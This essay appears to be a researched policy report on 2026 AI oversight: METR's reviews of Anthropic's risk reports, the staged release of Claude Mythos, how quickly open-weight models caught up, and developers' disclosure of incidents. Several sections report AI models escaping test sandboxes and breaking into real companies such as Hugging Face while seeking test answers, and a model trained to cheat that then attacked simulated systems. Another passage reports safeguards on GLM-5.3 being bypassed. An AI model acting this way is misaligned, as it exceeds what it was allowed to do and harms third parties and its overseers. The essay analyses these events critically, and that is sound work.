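Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings as low. In February it had rated the same risk as very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

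Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If capabilities keep rising, the main reason for reassurance will get weaker with each new model.

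METR also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version includes examples that are not in the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR worked from a single document, so it could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence but not whether the evidence was complete. An honest company can leave things out by accident, as Anthropic had done that summer. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while assembling material to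 share with METR, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. To its credit, it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions. But readers see only the reviews that the company doesn't veto, so a series of frank reviews is less reassuring than it would be if the company had no veto.

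Anthropic has since improved the terms. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team had six members, with company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of the risk analysis.

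METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on greater access. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. It could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The two reviews cover different risks, so greater access may not explain why METR's disagreement was more specific.

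Earlier in the year, METR also wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February version. These published criticisms are evidence against the suspicion that METR only approves what its hosts tell it.

Whether METR can hold Anthropic to anything is unsettled. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison on the grounds that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, citing METR's acknowledgement that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is the hardest to answer,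 because a bank can't dismiss a supervisor it dislikes. METR itself once disclaimed the role of auditor, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it said it had not meant to claim that it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, sees a different weakness. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so outside investigators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the investigators as well as the company, and a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly investigator. This would make a tester's reputation depend less on trust, but it would not give the tester access without the developer's consent.

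Most of these reviews also came too late to affect a release. METR's October review appeared 67 days after the report it assessed. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the public had already been using the model for weeks. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks of use. The reviews may influence how Anthropic builds and safeguards its next models, but they are a poor substitute for testing before release.

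### What would a developer lose by refusing?

A developer that refused every outside tester would face no penalty under the June order, and neither the British institute nor METR could compel it to give them access. California's Senate Bill 53 also leaves large developers free to do without outside evaluators, but it requires them to disclose how far such evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, so a refusal there should at least become known.

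The developer might gain up to 30 days, which is a third of the time between models if it releases one every three months. The gain is probably smaller, because outside tests can run alongside other launch preparations.

A developer that refuses outside testing would lose a chance to find its own mistakes, and the fourth break-in suggests that even preparing for an outsider's visit has some value. It might also lose customers who want independent evidence, though a company selling mainly on price may have few of these. For an American developer, the most serious consequences are likely to be political. The administration can make life difficult for a company in ways unrelated to the testing framework, and a company that has signed the White House accord would also be breaking its word on independent auditors. How much a refusal hurts the developer depends on the mood of customers and officials,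 so it may vary greatly from year to year.

Some developers are already outside parts of the system. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI and all Chinese developers did not. A company that missed this pilot may still accept other testing, and xAI has since signed the White House accord.

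None of the best-known Chinese AI companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, is publicly known to give METR or the American or British institute access to its models before release. Since August 2023, however, Chinese rules have required a security assessment before a company offers the public an AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Unlike the American and British tests, this assessment is legally required, but it mostly covers the content of a model's answers rather than dangerous abilities such as hacking.

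Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders can test the models without asking the developer. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models this way and published its evaluation in September 2025. A tester who finds a dangerous ability can warn people, but the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

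## Does limiting access to a new model work if a rival does not?

Staged access is mostly meant to give defenders time. A model that can find software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, and a limited release lets the defenders start early. Their head start lasts until attackers can get a comparable model, and the developer can't control when a rival will release one.

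The useful *window* is the time between when defenders get access to a model and when a comparable model becomes freely available. An open-weight model is the clearest case of free availability, because anyone can download its weights and its developer can't monitor or ban users. If several rivals are building such a model, the window ends when the first of them publishes, even if the others wait.

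### Comparing the window with the time a fix takes

A software flaw remains dangerous until someone finds it, confirms it is real and reports it to the maintainers, the maintainers write a patch, and users install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws found by the company's Mythos model took two weeks to patch on average, and that the software industry customarily withholds details for about 45 days after a patch appears so that users have time to install it. Assuming that checking and reporting take 30 days, the whole process takes 30 + 14 + 45 = 89 days from discovery.

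If the window lasts W days, defenders can fully close only the flaws they find in the first W − 89 days. The table assumes they find five a day.

| Window | Days on which a discovery is early enough | Flaws closed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 121 | 605 |
| 120 days | 31 | 155 |
| 90 days | 1 | 5 |
| 60 days | 0 | 0 |

A rival that shortens the head start from 120 days to 90 removes nearly all of the benefit, even though it removes only a quarter of the time. In practice, the benefit would shrink more gradually, because some users install a patch within hours and others never do. But a head start shorter than the repair process does little good, and speeding up repairs helps as much as delaying the rival.

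### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 delayed public access to a full-size model by about six months. In February the company published a small version but held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In August two young researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the same size. OpenAI released its own largest version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 turned out to be much less dangerous than feared, so the episode is a poor test of whether such a delay helps.

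Meta's limits on access to LLaMA, its first language model of that name, lasted about a week. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights to researchers who applied for them, and in early March someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. A single leak defeated the limits without any rival having to catch up with Meta. A developer can avoid this risk by keeping the weights and letting selected users send requests to its own computers. A dishonest user can still misuse or resell access but has no copy of the weights to pass on.

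### What defenders did with Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to offer it to the public. According to the company, this was the first model that could build sophisticated hacking tools from start to finish on its own. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to deploying them safely. The programmer Simon Willison accepted the case for a delay in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

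Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, launched with eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the new group includes suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and estimates that a major attack on most of its members could affect more than 100 million people.

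By 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which is free for anyone to use and often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

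Even if all 75 patches arrived in the 45 days after the launch, that is only five every three days. At that rate, maintainers would need more than two years to patch all 1,357 reported and confirmed flaws. Finishing within four months would take about 11 patches a day. Anthropic reasonably expected the pace to pick up, since most of the reports were recent. But its two-week average patch time probably understates how long patching takes, because it includes only flaws already patched.

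The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched. That complaint is fair for the open-source results but not for Mozilla's. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers already had equally good tools and the restriction gave defenders no extra time.

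The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence against the broader suspicion that Mythos was nothing special. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. But carrying out a long attack is a different skill from finding a flaw, so Schneier could still be right about the narrower claim. Outsiders also can't check most of Anthropic's count while the details remain secret. Publishing them early would help attackers, but keeping them secret means readers have to rely on Anthropic, which benefits from the publicity.

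### How soon did others catch up?

Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open models by finding an older closed model that scores about the same as a new open one and counting the time between them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for hacking, using cyber ranges and shorter tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also has an index of general ability, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts how many days open models took to reach earlier leading scores.

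The newest hacking comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the models performed about equally well on three new cyber ranges. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June and is one of the two models that the US government placed under export controls. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

| Measurement | Ability | Gap |
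|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

These figures come from different tests, so differences between rows may not reflect a trend. But AISI's own two estimates suggest that the hacking gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, and AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since. Open models also seem to lag further in hacking than in general ability, so someone who planned around Raschka's 93 days would probably underestimate the time available to repair software.

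For Mythos Preview, the window closed with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Anyone could download it by 29 September, 175 days after Anthropic's announcement, so the window lasted between four and six months. In early June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai announced its model only ten weeks later.

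On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making a cheap rival look dangerous. But the American government's testing centre, which had stopped publishing its reports by August, did publish one on GLM-5.3 and ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking ability. Barry's estimate also roughly fits, since six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, about when Mythos Preview appeared.

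Anthropic's lead over other closed models was much shorter. AISI found a similarly large jump in hacking ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month as in Mythos Preview. A closed rival can also make limited access less effective by selling to customers it hasn't vetted, but it can still monitor for misuse and cut off users.

Z.ai partly followed the norm, publicly citing safety as a reason for delaying the release of its model's weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese developer had done this before. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher as seeing a sign of more sophisticated risk management in China. The delay is modest evidence that staged access is spreading as a custom beyond the American companies. But it lasted less than seven weeks, which is too short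 for most repairs on the figures above, and nobody can reverse the release that followed.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its officials said attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a developer's computers, so keeping a model closed doesn't keep every criminal away from it.

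The timing makes GLM-5.3 an obvious possible cause of the rise in attacks. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Then the weights of GLM-5.3, a much stronger open model, spread, and the NCSC reported the rise.

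The AI-driven attacks reported so far do not seem to depend on access to the newest models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that hackers were getting good results from older open models such as DeepSeek's. In one attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw that gives intruders access to a database.

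These attackers didn't need a model like Mythos, so their success is weak evidence that restricting it failed. A model's price may matter more to them than its ability. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, but at that price a criminal looking for any poorly defended organisation can afford many failed attempts.

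### Large companies first

One objection to staged access is that it mainly helps large, established companies. Launch partners Google, Microsoft and Nvidia build their own AI models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access may help them win business from smaller firms that were left out. Anthropic chose the partners, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the ones it added in June. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic picked them for their importance to the public or their value as customers.

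Organisations that joined later also had less time. The first partners had between 129 and 175 days before GLM-5.3 caught up, while an organisation that joined on 2 June had between 73 and 119. If repairs take 89 days, 73 days is too short to fix even a flaw found on the first day. Everyone outside the programme had no head start of their own. Anthropic thought that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. The programme included about 200 groups, at most one in a thousand of that number.

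A defender of staged access can reply that patches reach more people than the model does. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, its users benefit without using Mythos. Similarly, Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge a website's proof of identity, and the maintainers have since patched it. If a developer can admit only 50 organisations, those that write the most widely used code are a sensible choice, and many of them are bound to be large.

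Smaller companies also had a partial substitute. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They worked faster than the open-source maintainers largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

The reply works for software whose makers issue patches and whose users install them. It is weakest for organisations that may never install the patch, such as a small clinic with old equipment and no security staff. Paying for open-source maintenance and helping such organisations update would probably do more for them than admitting another bank or chipmaker to the programme. A longer list of named partners, chosen by published criteria, would at least make favouritism easier to spot.

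### After an open release

Some writers think restricting access was barely worth the trouble. In June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to focus on strengthening defences. Uren described a hacker in Ethiopia who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged a total of only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, because the hacker claimed to be doing authorised security tests.

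Uren concluded that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. But this also supports staged access, since vetting users is one way to learn their intent before giving them a powerful model. The delay before wider release also gives defenders time to build better defences.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April. Lambert expected more security incidents but thought they would look like existing trends speeding up. By the end of the month, after a flood of newly disclosed critical flaws that people were calling "Black October", Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted being nervous about it (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). If Lambert is right, Anthropic's restriction didn't avert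 a catastrophe. It could still have been useful, because a delay of several months helps when damage would otherwise arrive too fast.

An open release doesn't undo repairs defenders have finished. A flaw that Mozilla closed in April stays closed for everyone who has updated, whatever model an attacker downloads in September. For flaws that remain open, defenders lose their head start, and attackers may even learn from the repairs. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Slow updates are therefore more dangerous once such a model is public.

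A rival's open release shortens the benefit of limiting access, and ends nearly all of it if defenders have not yet had time to complete many repairs. GLM-5.3 arrived late enough for the first Glasswing partners to finish a good deal of work, but too early for most of the open-source backlog to be patched, unless patching sped up considerably after May.

Each more capable model starts a new period before open models catch up. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest range, which neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro had done, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A gap of four to seven months from that announcement would make a comparable open model publicly available between April and July 2027, or sooner if one developer decides not to wait.

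## What happens when a developer stops sharing safety information?

A developer that stops sharing safety information risks little unless someone notices and can penalize it. Who notices depends on who was supposed to get the information. Developers tell the public about a model through its system card. They tell each other about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and occasionally by testing one another's models. When a model harms someone, its developer can tell the victim.

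| Who is left uninformed | Who notices the silence | Who can punish it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Any researcher or reporter, on the day of release | Critics, customers and the developer's own staff |
| Rival developers | Other members of the same scheme, if anyone | Those members, by withholding information in return |
| Victims of an incident | Often nobody | The victims, by suing, calling the police or going public, if they find out |

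### xAI and Grok 4

A missing system card is the easiest of these omissions to notice, and xAI is the best test of what happens when a newcomer doesn't publish one. Elon Musk launched the company in July 2023, the same month that several leading developers promised the White House to publish reports on their most powerful models. xAI made no such promise, but it later accepted at least part of the rule. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, it signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which included being open about a model's capabilities and the results of risk assessments.

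In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would publish an update within three months. It missed that deadline. On 9 July it released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a system card.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said his criticism was not about competition. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's lack of reporting "reckless" and a break from "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least did something to assess safety and wrote up what they found. Marks also pointed out that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, a behavior xAI had not told anyone outside the company to expect.

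Press accounts differ over what Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said in its defence. Replying to a post which said, among other things, that xAI "didn't do any dangerous capability evals", Hendrycks quoted those words and wrote, "This is false." By this account, xAI ran at least one such test. But Hendrycks didn't say which tests xAI ran or what the results were, so outsiders couldn't judge from the reply whether the model was safe.

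xAI was more forthcoming about faults that users could see for themselves. When people caught Grok 4 looking up Musk's views, the company explained the cause, changed the model's instructions and posted the details online. But it did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed.

xAI kept an important customer despite the criticism. The week after the launch, the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling it set for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A buyer that large could have asked xAI to publish a card as a condition of the deal.

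### A limit that lasted eight days

On 20 August, 42 days after releasing Grok 4, xAI published a model card for it along with the overdue framework. The criticism may have helped prompt this, though xAI had already promised the framework.

The framework allowed xAI to release a model only if it lied less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The benchmark uses prompts that pressure a model to say something false. For example, a prompt might tell the model to promote a zoo and then have a tourist ask whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model is also asked the same question neutrally, to establish what it believes. If the two answers conflict, the model has lied.

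Eight days later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. Its model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI did not acknowledge that this broke its own rule, but argued that the model was less capable of causing harm than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those may be decent reasons to worry less about this model, but the framework made no exception for weaker models or coding tools.

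Outsiders know about the breach only because xAI published the number. In this respect the card worked as it should, because it let them hold the company to its promise. But xAI kept the model on sale, so disclosure did not correct the breach.

The limit was also a poor one. Dodging a question doesn't count as lying, so a model can pass without being honest very often. An earlier model, Grok 2, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%, with evasions and similar answers making up the rest. If it had lied in 46% of cases and evaded in 40%, it would have passed without being honest any more often. MASK also tests whether a model will lie when someone pushes it to, which has little to do with whether it would deceive its developer to pursue its own aims.

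A developer can also change a model card after publishing it. The first version of Grok 4's card named Britain's AISI as an outside tester of the model's hacking ability. Within two days xAI had removed the name without announcing the change, and the card still gave 20 August as the date of its last update. xAI kept the claim that third-party testing had found the model less able than a human professional. The change may have an innocent explanation, such as the institute not wanting to be named, but a reader of the new version could no longer ask the tester to confirm the result.

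xAI did keep publishing cards. The one for Grok 4.1, in November 2025, reported dishonesty just below the 50% limit. Its record in 2026 is mixed, since it stayed out of METR's pilot study but signed the White House accord. Overall, xAI moved from publishing nothing to publishing cards of its own design.

### Google and OpenAI had already made exceptions

Two established companies had weakened the practice three months before Grok 4. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card 22 days later, on 16 April. Google said the first release was experimental, which is the same kind of loophole as calling a launch a "preview". The model was then near the top of the public rankings and anyone could use it, so the label made little difference to the risk.

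OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said that it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This was a better excuse, because the 2023 White House promise covered models more powerful than any already available, and OpenAI had stronger models of its own. The following month, OpenAI put some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page. But a developer that decides for itself which models are at the frontier can also decide which ones need a card.

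| Model | Wait for a card | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | Never published | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 42 days | None |

xAI exposed a norm that was already weak on timing and scope. Google had shown that a card could come weeks after the model, and OpenAI had shown that a company could excuse a model from having one. The norm was firmer on whether a company's flagship model should have a card eventually. Both Google and OpenAI justified their lapses as exceptions, and people don't usually look for exceptions to a rule they think doesn't apply to them. xAI gave no reason, but then did what its critics wanted.

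After Grok 4's release, OpenAI still published a system card with GPT-5 on launch day in August 2025, and Google still published a model card with Gemini 3 Pro in November. If Grok 4 had broken a fragile norm, other companies should have stopped publishing soon afterwards. Their continued publication is only modest evidence that the norm is strong, since a developer with good results has commercial reasons to publish them.

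### Do the scores show a decline?

Counting cards does not measure what they contain. Three efforts to score companies give a broader view, but all rely heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100, with one point for each item of information they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest in 2025 with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

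The average score fell in 2025 partly because the researchers changed many of the indicators and scored xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. Adding secretive companies lowers the average even if no other company changes. For example, if ten companies average 46 and three newcomers average 20, the overall average is 40. So the index is good evidence that the industry was opaque in 2025, but weaker evidence that the established companies had become more opaque.

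The index also tests the idea that leading companies set the standard. The five Frontier Model Forum members it covered in 2025 all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little to gain from a high one. If so, public criticism can keep a company from falling far behind its peers but won't do much to improve the group as a whole.

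For its AI Safety Index, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. In the summer 2025 edition, Nolan reports, the institute found that no major company was adequately addressing the risks, although OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent. Anthropic had the best grade in the first edition, a C in December 2024, and received a C+ a year later. xAI remained well behind, but its grade rose from D− to D over the same period and did not fall after Grok 4.

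In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight commitments in the 2023 White House pledges. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero. A company could have excellent security and still score zero if it said nothing about it. A low score could therefore mean a broken promise or undisclosed work, and customers and rivals trying to judge whether a company is keeping its word can't tell which.

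### What developers tell each other

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum, which did not include xAI, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and new abilities that cause concern.

Outsiders can't observe these exchanges. If a member stopped contributing, the others might notice, but they might assume it had nothing to report. They could retaliate by sharing less, which would punish the silent company but also make everyone less safe. Developers face the same choice when a rival skips its tests.

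In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and both published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it expected to help with harmful requests, at least in versions without some of OpenAI's usual safeguards. OpenAI had declined to publish a system card for GPT-4.1, so the public got some of what the card might have contained from a rival, four months after the model's release.

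Such tests require both companies' consent. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in a dispute over commercial use, though it said it would keep access open for safety testing. The exception is encouraging, but Anthropic could have withdrawn that access too.

Information that one developer publishes can directly help another. In August 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a model in flawed environments that rewarded cheating, then tested it in simulations based partly on details OpenAI had published about its own break-in. The model attacked simulated outside systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Companies are tempted to stop this sort of sharing because, as in this case, the company that publishes bears the embarrassment while a competitor gets some of the benefit.

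### How the Hugging Face intrusion became known

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and, looking for the answers to the test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. The break-in is a good case for examining disclosure because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

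Hugging Face detected the intruder and announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that the company did not know which model was behind it, and that the company had told the police.

OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. Its investigators connected the activity to the break-in the next day, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. It did so very quickly, one day after finding the connection, when it could have stayed silent for longer while it investigated.

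OpenAI's first account, however, gave little detail. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate, but readers could easily have missed that the discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. AI executives pressed for more detail. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. A few days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post.

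The full report came on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published their own investigation the same day. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had seen an agent get forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed. So OpenAI had failed to share information effectively within the company before there was anything to tell outsiders. OpenAI deserves some credit for making an embarrassing admission that nobody outside could have forced.

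### One disclosure led to others

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found the three break-ins it disclosed that month, the earliest from April. All three involved test environments from Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several developers. Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact the victims on 27 July. On 30 July, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

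AISI discovered the Mythos 5 incident in its own testing on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) followed a week later and listed 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The report named both models, and in it AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider giving them internet access.

Meta was less forthcoming. It confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Information published the story as an exclusive, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Huo (2026) described Meta's statement as "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta promised a full retrospective after its investigation.

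Google stayed silent for much longer. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had felt the hacks did not require public disclosure.

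| Organisation | Knew of its incident | Told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |
| Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| AISI | 28 July | 4 August | 7 days |
| Google | Late July | 18 September | About 7 weeks |

The facts of Google's incident don't easily explain its decision. Gemini guessed a password and used publicly exposed login details, then stopped once it recognised that the targets were real. Anthropic published an account of a similar incident, in which Claude also used basic techniques. Both incidents happened in the same supplier's tests, and the companies learned of them within days of each other. They seem to have disagreed about whether they owed the public an account.

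The sequence also suggests that much depended on Hugging Face. Its notice came before OpenAI's admission, which prompted Anthropic's review. That review led Anthropic to alert Irregular, which told the other developers that week. OpenAI's own alert might well have uncovered the break-in without Hugging Face's notice. But some of Anthropic's incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic had no plan to search for them before OpenAI's admission.

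### What silence means

*The Courtesy Regime*, an essay published online that August, argues that people can learn nothing from a developer's silence when nobody has to report, because a company with no incidents looks the same as one that has hidden several. *The Courtesy Regime* lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers that had disclosed nothing. Meta's admission came within days, and Google had probably already heard from Irregular. Anyone who had taken Google's silence as a sign of better safety would have been wrong.

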